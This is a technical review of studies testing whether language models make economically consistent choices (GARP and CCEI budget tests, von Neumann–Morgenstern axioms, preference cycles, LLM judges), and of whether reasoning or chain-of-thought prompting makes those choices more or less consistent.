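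Randomness in sampling seems to matter less in budget-choice tests than in pairwise tests, where a model can appear coherent because it is decisive. Neither study found a noticeable change in scores when the temperature was raised as far as 1. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, however, some of the underlying preferences varied more from run to run at higher temperatures, so the CCEI evidently changes little even with a fair amount of variation.

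### Simple rules that score 1

Large models have almost no room to improve on these scores. GPT-4o scored 1.000 on the standard risk test, so reasoning first could only lower its score or leave it unchanged. An equal score with and without reasoning would not show that reasoning has no effect on consistency in general. Any benefit would be easier to see in a small model given all the rounds in one prompt, a setup in which Qwen scored 0.739.

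A high score is also possible without any weighing of options. Suppose a chooser puts 50 points in each account every time, whatever the rates. This maximizes a standard utility function, the Cobb–Douglas function

$$U(x_A, x_B) = x_A^{\alpha}\, x_B^{1-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. Someone with these preferences always spends a share $\alpha$ of the budget on A. A program that printed "50, 50" in every round would therefore have a CCEI of exactly 1. So would one that always put everything in A, or everything in the account with the better rate.

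A model might score well by making the same sort of choice every time, so Chen and colleagues also checked whether it bought less of whatever became more expensive. The correlation between relative price and relative quantity was between −0.951 and −0.992 for GPT-3.5 in the original format, and between −0.673 and −0.826 for people. This check rules out a model that always puts everything in A, but not the "50, 50" program, which gets a perfect −1 because 50 points buy fewer units as the price rises.

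Their estimates of the model's preferences suggest a rule that is almost as simple. They fitted utility functions with a weight $\alpha$ on one of the two goods and a curvature $\rho$, which determines how strongly the chooser shifts towards the cheaper one. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a point buys $r_A$ units of A or $r_B$ units of B, the best division of points between A and B is

$$\frac{a_A}{a_B} = \left(\frac{r_A}{r_B}\right)^{\rho/(1-\rho)}.$$

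At $\rho = 0.5$ the exponent is 1, and the chooser divides the points in proportion to the exchange rates. With rates of 0.8 and 0.5, A gets about 62 points and B gets 38. For GPT-3.5, the estimated weights were between 0.501 and 0.512 in all four domains, and the curvatures were between 0.466 and 0.520. People's curvatures ranged from 0.330 for gifts to strangers to 0.981 for payments over time. The model apparently treated meat and tomatoes much as it treated money for itself and a stranger. These estimates pool all the model's choices, so they don't prove that it followed the rule in every round. Still, a single numerical rule applied in all four domains would explain the estimates better than four separate sets of preferences.

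Such habits may also help explain the low scores with reworded prices. Chen and colleagues suggest that "50-50 split" is a common phrase in training text and that it drew the model towards the middle when the wording was unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, since always splitting exactly 50–50 would have scored 1. The model must have strayed from the middle erratically or switched between rules.

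The CCEI can be high even when a model changes how it divides its budget between rounds. Suppose a model with 10 points spends 30% of them on A in one round and 70% in another. If the prices are (1, 2) and then (2, 1), it buys (3, 3.5) and then (3.5, 3). In each round, the other round's bundle would have cost 9.5 points, so the CCEI is 0.95, as high as many human scores. If the model instead spends 70% on A first and 30% second, it buys (7, 1.5) and then (1.5, 7). Neither bundle was affordable in the other round, so the CCEI is 1. More rounds would give more chances to detect the change, but the score would still depend on which prices coincided with which share. Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) makes this criticism more generally, with examples in which a chooser's preferences become less stable but the index does not reflect it. If reasoning led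 a model to value the accounts differently each time, the CCEI might miss much of the change.

### Harder budget tests

Andrews observes that the GPT-3.5 experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that GARP may be a more demanding test in richer settings. In the original test, 99.9% of simulated choosers who divided their points at random violated GARP, but a chooser that follows a simple rule can pass easily.

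A test with two goods also can't detect every kind of inconsistency. With two goods, any set of choices that violates GARP includes two rounds that directly contradict each other, as in the worked example. A three-way cycle in which every pair of choices is consistent can occur only with three or more goods. High scores on two-good tests therefore provide little evidence about the kind of preference cycles that pairwise studies count.

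However, adding goods without adding rounds makes the test easier to pass. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) illustrates this with two budgets. With two goods, about 82% of all possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP, and adding a third good raises this to about 95%. A contradiction requires the chooser to spend heavily on particular goods at particular prices, and most ways of dividing a budget among many goods spread it too thinly for that. For a fixed number of rounds, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as goods are added. Further rounds can only add contradictions, so a harder test needs more rounds as well as more goods. This is difficult with people, who get tired, but Andrews points out that researchers can generate both problems and answers cheaply when the chooser is a language model.

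Another way to make the test harder is to require more than consistency with some utility function. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues' *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) calculates scores like the CCEI for stricter theories of choice under uncertainty, including expected utility, which the next section covers. One of these scores measures how close the choices come to avoiding options that are worse on any reasonable view of the odds. An example is putting everything in the account with the worse rate when two accounts are equally likely to pay out. A model that always chose account A would score 1 on the CCEI but lower on this measure. The "50, 50" program would still score well, because a cautious investor could sensibly make the same choices.

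Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, built a longer test about morality. Each of 39 models faced 161 rounds of five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings or to use personal data without consent for the good of society. The model answered each question on a scale from 0 to 5 by picking one of 100 sets of answers. Every set satisfied a constraint like a budget, so agreeing more on one question might mean agreeing less on another. Some of the "prices" in this constraint were negative, because the best answer to a moral question isn't necessarily the highest number.

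The 100 sets were selected at random and often did not include the one a consistent model would have chosen, so even a fairly coherent model could violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's score with the scores of simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Seven models scored higher than 95% of the random choosers. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have scored this high by luck, so some of the consistency is probably real. But the other 32 models did not do clearly better than chance, and none satisfied GARP strictly.

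The seven models that passed were all ordinary chat models. They included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet but also a Llama model with only a billion parameters, so passing did not require much ability or any training to reason. These models may again have followed a simple rule. Their estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale, and a model that picked the option nearest to neutral would appear to have stable moral preferences.

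### The missing comparison

No published budget test appears to compare the same model's choices with reasoning on and off. The GPT-3.5 experiment and its successors show that models can satisfy GARP without a thinking mode, but they don't show whether reasoning would help the models that fail. Andrews cites evidence that more reasoning improves compliance with the axioms of expected utility, but that evidence doesn't come from budget tests.

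The comparison would require few simulations. Wang and colleagues calculated that 24 per condition would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01 in the CCEI on the risk task, if scores varied as much as they had in the earlier GPT-3.5 experiment. Small models' scores vary more, so they would need more simulations. It would also be better to run each round in a fresh conversation, because in the standard format a model sees its earlier answers and can copy whatever rule it used in the first round. That could hide any effect of reasoning in the other 24 rounds.

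The documentation of *PyGAAMAS*, simulation software from the French computer science laboratory LIRIS, compares the CCEI scores of different models, some of which were trained to reason. In a 25-round investment game, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.0, as did GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model. Another version of DeepSeek-R1, apparently a smaller one, scored between 0.15 and 0.83.

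The scoring looks wrong, so these results don't establish that reasoning made the second version erratic. The documentation defines each asset's price as the return per point, then uses it as if it were a cost. Suppose the returns on the two assets are 0.8 and 0.5 in one round and reversed in the next, and a model puts all 100 points in the better asset both times. Those choices are consistent, but in each round the formula values the chosen basket at 80 and the other round's basket at 50. The choices therefore count as contradictory, and the CCEI is 0.625. A model that always split its points equally would get 1. If the software works as its documentation describes, some of the low scores may belong to models that were investing well.

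*LLM economicus?* (2024) tried to steer GPT-4 towards rational behaviour in 56 versions of economic games, and found that chain-of-thought prompting had little effect. The study measured the attitudes implied by the model's choices, such as aversion to risk or loss, and did not test GARP. It also used GPT-4, which is several generations old.

The closest thing to the missing comparison is in PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a software documentation page, and uses menus instead of budgets. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made five kinds of office decision, such as where to send a support ticket or what to do with a job application. Each kind had five possible actions and ten written cases. For every case, the model chose one action from each of the ten possible pairs and from each of five sets of three. Choosing an action reveals a preference for it over the others on the menu, so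 the same logic applies as with budgets.

One prompt only told the model to pick an action, and another asked for numbered reasoning. At temperature 0, a case passed if a single ranking of the five actions explained all 15 choices. At temperature 0.7, the model answered each menu 20 times, and a case passed if a stable mixture of rankings could explain how often it chose each action.

| Decision | Temperature 0, bare | Temperature 0, reasoning | Temperature 0.7, bare | Temperature 0.7, reasoning |
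|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 90% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Technical alerts | 80% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Content moderation | 90% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Job applications | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Procurement | 70% | 90% | 67% | 63% |

At temperature zero, reasoning raised the number of cases passed from 40 to 43 out of 50. At temperature 0.7, it raised the number from 24 to 26 out of 40, excluding procurement, which had incomplete data. Each cell had ten cases, so one case makes a difference of 10 percentage points. Prompt wording alone had effects just as large. The model passed 44 cases at temperature zero with a prompt that told it to prefer automated actions but did not ask for reasoning.

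Some of the failures show that a small change can alter the model's choice. For one job applicant, the model chose "phone screen" when the only other option was "hold". When the options also included "reject", it chose "hold", which was now the middle option. The prompt gave the model explicit if-then rules, which one might expect to prevent this reversal.

PrefGraph deserves less weight than a research paper with full methods. It covers one small model, which also wrote the cases, and does not report how much reasoning the model produced. According to one passage on the page, only 150 of the 250 combinations of case and prompt had enough data, although the main results appear to include all 250. The figures make a very large benefit from chain-of-thought prompting unlikely for this model and these decisions, but they can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

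## Choices between lotteries

In economics, a lottery is any option with stated outcomes and probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $20 and otherwise nothing. Two studies from 2026 compared small models' risky choices with and without reasoning, a comparison that is missing for budget tests. They reached nearly opposite conclusions. One found that thinking made choices more rational, and the other found that asking for an explanation made position bias worse.

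### The four axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions for rational preferences between lotteries. Completeness requires the chooser to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out preference cycles. Continuity requires that some mixture of a better and a worse outcome be exactly as good as one in between. For example, someone who prefers $30 to $20 and $20 to $10 must be indifferent between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10 at some probability of winning $30.

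Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, never reverse a preference. Many people choose a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but then choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each, so these choices violate independence. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) treats this example as a case of the Allais paradox, the best-known violation of independence.

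Preferences that satisfy all four axioms fit a utility function $u$. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $x_i$ in lotteries $L$ and $M$, the chooser weakly prefers $L$ exactly when

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \ge \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i).$$

No such function fits the choices in the example. With $u(0)$ set to zero, the first choice implies $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$. Dividing by four gives $0.25\,u(3000) > 0.2\,u(4000)$, but the second choice implies the reverse. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes an alternative reading by the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which the choices violate completeness rather than independence because the chooser cannot fully compare some of the options.

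Maximizing expected value is the special case in which utility equals the amount of money. A chooser who does this takes the gamble on $4,000 both times, since its expected value is $3,200 against $3,000 in the first choice and $800 against $750 in the second.

### Axiom tests with thinking on and off

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested all four axioms. They made a same-weights comparison by running Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B with thinking mode on and off, and a sibling comparison between the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B. They also tested two Llama 3.1 models that have no thinking mode. All models ran at temperature zero.

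The completeness test asked a model to choose between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and then showed them in the opposite order. The model failed if it could not decide or if its choice changed with the order, so this test largely measured position bias. The transitivity test had the model compare every pair from a set of three options. The continuity test had it choose between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10 as the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and the model was supposed to switch only once. The independence test checked whether the model's preference stayed the same when a third lottery was mixed into both options.

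Thinking models satisfied the axioms more often than non-thinking models across model families and sizes, and the researchers draw the same conclusion from the results for individual axioms. They call the use of non-thinking models in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded".

The tests were easier than the names of the axioms suggest. The continuity and independence prompts included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, so the model could calculate the right answer to each question. One independence question offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is better for anyone who prefers more money, whatever their attitude to risk. The choice between a certain $3,000 and a gamble on $4,000 is much harder, because the larger prize is not guaranteed.

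One transitivity question compared a lie that saves a life with silence and honesty, which both lead to a death. A model that prefers the lie to both alternatives cannot have cyclic preferences, however it ranks the other two. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that thinking helps small models avoid mistakes, but weaker evidence about preferences that are hard to reconcile.

In another set of questions, models chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose expected value was 5 to 15% higher or lower, without being told what to maximize. Without thinking, a model often chose the gamble about as frequently when it was worth less than the sure amount as when it was worth more. With thinking, models switched sharply to the gamble at about the point where its expected value exceeded the sure amount. Qwen3 4B also gave gains and losses about equal weight when thinking, whereas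 people typically weigh losses more heavily.

### Where thinking did not help

Most of the models were strongly averse to ambiguity, meaning unknown probabilities. When a red ball won the prize, they nearly always preferred an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to one with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem neutral. This preference for the known urn is not inconsistent alone, because a chooser might suspect that the second urn contains few red balls. It would be inconsistent to also prefer the known urn when a black ball wins.

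The models' prices contradicted each other more clearly. Tak and colleagues found that every model they tested would pay more for an item than it would accept to sell it. This is the reverse of the endowment effect, in which people usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. For mugs, notebooks and other small goods, Qwen3 4B in thinking mode would accept $5.17 on average but pay up to $7.89. A trader could sell it one of these goods at the higher price, buy it back at the lower one, and earn an average of $2.72 each time.

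The researchers wondered whether the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. When they told it that the item was a gift and someone else wanted to buy it, its average selling price was $4.13, compared with $3.84 when they told it that the owner wanted to get rid of the item. Both prices were still well below the buying price. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful has taught them to set fair prices even when they are selling.

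The models also had trouble with delayed payments. With thinking on, Qwen3 4B required less compensation for longer delays. Qwen3 8B required more in both modes, as expected, but the size of the increase depended on whether thinking was on. In one chain of thought, it compared $100 today with $105 tomorrow, tried several interest rates, reversed its conclusion repeatedly and answered "Indifferent". The question gave no interest rate, so no calculation could settle the choice.

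### Reasoning and induced emotion

Tak and colleagues also tried to induce emotions, either by prompting a model to act as if it felt an emotion or by adding a pattern associated with that emotion to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A prompt to act afraid made Qwen3 4B refuse nearly every gamble while thinking, and a prompt to act angry made it gamble even when the sure amount was worth more. Changing the activations had smaller effects, and the model's choices still depended on expected value.

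When prompted to act out an emotion, thinking models shifted their choices more reliably in the directions found in human studies. The researchers suggest that reasoning can lead a model to act on the emotion. One question offered a choice between saving one life for certain and a gamble that would save either three or five, so the gamble was better whatever happened. Qwen3 4B, prompted to act afraid, calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average but chose to save one, reasoning that a frightened person would want certainty. Prompted to act angry, it chose the gamble.

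The axiom scores fell only modestly under either method. A model that refuses every gamble can satisfy transitivity perfectly, so a good score does not show that its choices are hard to manipulate. In the chain of thought described at the start, a model lost track of whether to name the better or the worse payment. That model was Qwen3 8B with a fear pattern added to its activations, so the example is poor evidence about how ordinary reasoning goes wrong.

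### A model of position bias

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Buchanan and Foster, comes to a less favourable conclusion about reasoning. They gave models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the return varies. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

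and that the gap between its scores for the answers "A" and "B" is

$$z_A - z_B = \alpha + \kappa\,(V_A - V_B).$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures risk aversion. When $\beta$ is zero, only the expected return matters. The scale $\kappa$ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice, so a higher $\kappa$ makes choices more deterministic. The parameter $\alpha$ measures position bias and is positive if the model favours the first option.

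Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while portfolio B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. For Qwen3 8B answering directly, the estimated values are 4.6 for A and 10.3 for B, and the score gap is about −1.5. The model would choose A, the safer portfolio, 19% of the time when it comes first and 11% when it comes second.

In the main experiment, each model answered with a single letter. In a follow-up, four of the models were told to explain their reasoning first. The table shows the estimates for direct answers and then for answers with reasoning. The last column is the size of $\alpha$ divided by $\kappa$, which is the advantage in value, roughly in percentage points of return, that an option needs to overcome position bias.

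| Model | Position bias $\alpha$ | Scale $\kappa$ | Risk aversion $\beta$ | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 → 2.628 | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 4.5 → 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 → 1.520 | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 3.9 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 → 2.134 | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 2.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 → −1.141 | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 1.0 → 1.9 |

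Reasoning raised $\kappa$ in every model, though only slightly in Gemma. The advantage needed (last column) also rose in all four models, so position bias grew faster than the strength of their preferences. If reasoning had only sharpened the models' choices, $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ would have grown in proportion and the advantage needed would not have changed.

The reversal in Qwen3 8B is less certain. The researchers had picked these pairs of portfolios to make the estimates precise. When they drew pairs at random instead, Qwen's direct answers had an average bias of −0.987, so it already favoured the second option without reasoning. The other three models had similar biases in both sets of pairs. Qwen's change of sign may therefore reflect the choice of pairs as much as the reasoning. The evidence that reasoning increased position bias is stronger for the other three models.

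Position bias affects the outcome only when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster swapped the positions of two portfolios and counted how often seven models, answering directly, picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of pairs that the models valued about equally.

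### Why the studies disagree

Model size does not explain the disagreement. Both studies tested Qwen3 8B, and the other models they tested with reasoning had 4 to 9 billion parameters.

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap between the two studies' results. Buchanan and Foster averaged the two orders of each pair before they looked for preference cycles, and found that the direct answers of the models with public weights were transitive in 96 to 100% of the triples they scored. Tak and colleagues counted it as a failure when a model changed its choice after the order of the options was swapped. A model could do well in the first study and badly in the second if its average ranking was transitive but its individual answers depended on the order. Question difficulty also matters, because even a large position bias would rarely change a choice between $20 and $30.

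The kind of reasoning also differed, since Tak and colleagues used models trained to reason, while Buchanan and Foster only asked for an explanation. Training that rewards correct answers may teach a model to check its arithmetic, whereas an ordinary chat model may generate reasons for the option it was already likely to choose. Buchanan and Foster similarly suggest that the written reasoning may rationalize position bias. This is plausible, but neither study tried both methods on the same questions. Running Qwen3 8B in thinking mode on the portfolios would be a simple test.

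Some evidence suggests that prompting alone can have the effect that Tak and colleagues found. Mikaelson and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI models on the 20-point gamble with built-in reasoning turned off, and compared a prompt for an explanation with a prompt for only the answer. The older models came closer to maximizing expected value when prompted for an explanation. Showing all eleven sure amounts together, which makes them easier to compare, had a similar effect.

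The subject of the question may matter more than the method. The portfolio prompts already stated the expected return, so maximizing it required no calculation. Yet all four models remained risk-averse after reasoning, and two became more so. There is also a lot of conventional advice to invest cautiously. When Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to invest a teachers' pension fund, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse, although they were close to risk-neutral in nearly all the other realistic scenarios.

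### Consistency that comes from a rule

A program that computed expected values and picked the larger would satisfy all four axioms. Independence, for example, follows from a line of algebra. If the researcher keeps a proportion $w$ of each option and replaces the rest with lottery $N$, the difference in expected value becomes

$$EV(wL + (1-w)N) - EV(wM + (1-w)N) = w\,[EV(L) - EV(M)].$$

The difference shrinks but keeps its sign, so the program never reverses its choice. The program is consistent because it follows a formula, much as a program that always splits its budget equally gets a perfect CCEI. If reasoning makes models more consistent about lotteries by leading them to use this formula, they may not become more consistent on questions that have no formula.

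Mikaelson and colleagues found some support for this in realistic scenarios where models did not maximize expected value. In three of them, a bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Rewording the prompt moved the models' estimated preferences by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardized scale. In three others, a bad outcome only meant a lower number, such as less revenue, and rewording moved the preferences by 0.15 to 0.24.

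The researchers tentatively suggest that a model's choices are stable when the scenario commits it to one rule, such as maximizing a number or never crossing a threshold. Without such a rule, the model has to choose each time between maximizing and being cautious, and small differences in wording can change the result. This explanation rests on only six scenarios, but it fits the inconsistent choices between $100 today and $105 tomorrow.

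On this account, reasoning could make choices less consistent when it raises considerations that favor different options. Claude Opus 5 may be an example. In one response about the pension fund, it calculated that the risky fund had the higher expected return, 7% against 6%, but chose the safe one because retired teachers could not easily absorb a shortfall. In other scenarios it raised similar concerns and still chose the gamble. It was also the least stable of the four leading models on the basic gamble. However, those models differ in many other ways, and the reasons Opus 5 gives may not determine its choice.

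Even models that appear to choose by expected value do not always do so. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the expected value for certainty when it was worth $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lower stakes and 15% at the higher. When the options have the same expected value, the rule does not favour either one. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that on such questions most of the nine models tested preferred the sure amount and gambled 11 to 38% of the time. Repeating these questions with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning makes choices more consistent when expected values are equal.

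Even if a model chooses consistently between lotteries, its choices may also be a poor predictor of its advice. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models, generally at a medium reasoning setting. They compared each model's lottery choices with its advice on human-written dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. The lottery choices did not predict how risky the advice was, but the models' answers to survey questions about taking risks did. Fish and colleagues had excluded models whose answers were too erratic to show a preference, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason the lottery choices did not predict the advice.

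## Pairwise comparisons and preference cycles

A model can often calculate which of two lotteries is worth more from their probabilities and prizes, but it can't calculate which of two summaries is better or which of two jokes is funnier. To test consistency on these choices, researchers show a model many pairs from a set of options and look for preference cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Two studies compared models with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and both found more cycles with chain-of-thought. However, the way they counted cycles probably explains part of the increase.

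### Counting cycles

The smallest cycle has three options. Three pairs can come out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles, so a chooser that flips coins produces a cycle in 25% of triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. If option $i$ wins $w_i$ of its comparisons, it does this in $\binom{w_i}{2}$ triples, so the number of cyclic triples among $n$ options is

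$$\binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

For example, if five options win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, there are 10 − 8 = 2 cyclic triples.

Cycles can also be longer, such as A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. But if the model has compared every pair, three of the options in a longer cycle always form a cycle themselves. In this example, if the model prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C, then A, C and D do. Counting cyclic triples can therefore miss a cycle only when some comparisons are missing.

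*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used larger sets. Its transitivity score is the share of randomly sampled five-option sets that contain no cycle. The ten pairwise choices in such a set have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible outcomes, of which only $5! = 120$ contain no cycle, so random choice would score about 12%. A set fails if even one of its ten triples is cyclic, and at most five can be. A score of 74% therefore means that between 2.6% and 13% of triples are cyclic.

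The order of the options can affect the number of cycles detected. Liu and colleagues' procedure for detecting cycles presents each pair once, always with the item earlier in the list first. A model that always picked the first option would reproduce the list's order and score 100%.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity, introduced earlier, has a stricter counterpart. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that the model chooses A over B. If $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half, the weak condition requires only that $p_{AC}$ be at least one half too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires

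$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, choosing A over C 85% of the time satisfies both conditions. A rate of 65% satisfies only the weak condition, and a rate of 40% satisfies neither.

The strong condition follows if the language model has a single ranking and the same kind of random noise affects every option. A is further above C than above B, so the choice between A and C should be at least as one-sided as the choice between A and B. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common version of this idea, the odds multiply. Odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1 give 28 to 3, so the language model should choose A over C about 90% of the time.

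As described earlier, a chooser with one mild ranking produces some cycles by chance. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, made a further point about people: someone whose preferences change from moment to moment can look intransitive even if they are transitive at every moment. Suppose a person switches between three rankings and uses each a third of the time: A, B, C; then B, C, A; then C, A, B. They prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, B to C two-thirds of the time, and C to A two-thirds of the time, which violates even weak stochastic transitivity. If a researcher asks about each pair once, on separate occasions, the chance of a cycle is

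$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

which is worse than coin-flipping. The triangle inequality allows for this kind of switching. Here the three probabilities add up to exactly 2, so the person passes.

### Ten models with and without a chain of thought

Liu and colleagues compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting in ten chat models, which are now several generations old. The models compared items in pairs, judging which summary of a text was more coherent (16 summaries for each of 100 texts), which passage was more relevant to a query (20 passages for each of 21 queries), and which event in a short story came later (70 stories). The table shows the transitivity score in percent, first for direct answers and then with reasoning.

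| Model | Summaries | Passages | Story events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.3 → 42.6 | 68.1 → 50.8 | 88.4 → 40.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.6 → 55.8 | 88.2 → 60.8 | 95.3 → 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 → 65.0 | 73.0 → 69.3 | 88.2 → 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1 → 64.7 | 90.5 → 64.9 | 95.9 → 66.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 87.8 → 46.4 | 91.5 → 64.5 | 93.5 → 69.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 92.8 → 67.9 | 92.5 → 61.2 | 97.2 → 81.2 |
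| Phi-3 medium | 96.2 → 82.3 | 93.7 → 89.0 | 93.4 → 81.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 → 74.0 | 89.9 → 89.9 | 96.0 → 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5 → 63.3 | 89.8 → 79.3 | 86.2 → 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 93.1 → 79.4 | 95.1 → 94.2 | 93.8 → 81.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not generally improve consistency and in some cases lowered transitivity. This understates the decline they measured, since transitivity fell in 29 of the 30 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. On summaries, average transitivity dropped from 91% to 64%.

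Reasoning reduced transitivity but had a mixed effect on consistency when the options were swapped. The share of choices that stayed the same after a swap rose in 17 of the 30 comparisons and fell in 13. On summaries, the models agreed with human raters 65.6% of the time on average when answering directly and 65.5% with reasoning, so the direct answers were more transitive but no closer to human judgment. On story events, which have right answers, reasoning reduced accuracy by about six points.

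Position bias may have inflated the transitivity scores for direct answers. Mistral 7B scored 95.1% for transitivity on summaries, but only 59.9% of its choices stayed the same when the options swapped positions, not much above the 50% that coin-flipping would give. Coin-flipping would also give a transitivity score of about 12%, so the model was not choosing at random. It probably favoured one position much of the time, which under this procedure produces a ranking without cycles. With reasoning, a similar share of its choices (65.3%) stayed the same after a swap, but its transitivity fell to 64.7%. One explanation is that its inconsistency had become haphazard instead of systematic.

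Sampling may also have added cycles. A direct answer can be chosen without a random draw by taking whichever option has a probability of at least one half, but a chain of thought has to be generated token by token. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues sampled ten chains per question at a temperature of 0.7 and found that models whose answers agreed more often across the ten chains were also more transitive. If they generated the chains in the main comparison similarly, some of the extra cycles are noise. Both problems make the drop hard to interpret, but neither is evidence that reasoning made these models more transitive.

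### A model that judges other models

Researchers often use one language model to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Preference cycles matter because some leaderboards rank chatbots by how often they beat a fixed opponent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judge 20 chatbots against one another. When they used each chatbot in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% kept the same rank throughout.

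To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers picked three chatbots of similar quality and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their replies to 805 instructions. It judged each pair in both orders at temperature zero. They averaged each reply's probability over the two orders and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Some prompts also included a checklist of yes-or-no questions written for that instruction. The figures in the table are numbers of instructions.

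| Prompt | Order never changed a verdict | Intransitive, with ties | Cycles, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Direct answer, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Chain of thought | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Chain of thought, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |

Reasoning reduced position bias, the opposite of what Buchanan and Foster found for much smaller models choosing portfolios. But it doubled the number of cycles. Almost all the cycles occurred on ambiguous instructions, meaning those where the order of the replies changed at least one of the three verdicts. Reasoning raised the share of ambiguous instructions with cycles from 11% to 30%. Instructions where order never mattered produced one cycle with reasoning and one without.

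The count with ties includes intransitive patterns that are not full cycles, such as A beating B while C ties with both. A judge could easily produce this pattern when C falls between A and B and the differences are small. The count without ties is therefore a better measure of cycles, and it rose from 23 to 47.

Averaging the two orders may explain part of that rise too. Suppose that in a direct answer the judge gives a reply an 80% chance of winning when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 60%, a clear preference. By the end of a chain of thought, the judge has usually named a winner, so its probabilities are probably close to 0 or 100%. If swapping the replies reverses the verdict, the average is close to 50%, and tiny differences decide which reply wins. Three comparisons among three replies, all decided this way, would form a cycle about a quarter of the time.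 This would also explain why the extra cycles appeared only where order mattered.

### How reasoning can reduce position bias and add cycles

Both research groups suspect that a model's standard of judgment changes between comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text causes this change. Xu and colleagues say the judge's preferences among similar replies resemble rock-paper-scissors.

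For example, someone might ask a model to compare three apartments, each scored out of ten for rent, commute and space. Higher is better, so a cheap apartment scores high on rent.

| Apartment | Rent | Commute | Space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |

Suppose a model answering directly makes a rough estimate of each total and picks the first apartment unless the second is at least two points better. If each pair is presented in alphabetical order, the model prefers A to B, A to C, and C to B, so its ranking is A, C, B. If every pair is reversed, its ranking is C, B, A. Two of its three choices depend on the order, but neither set of choices contains a cycle.

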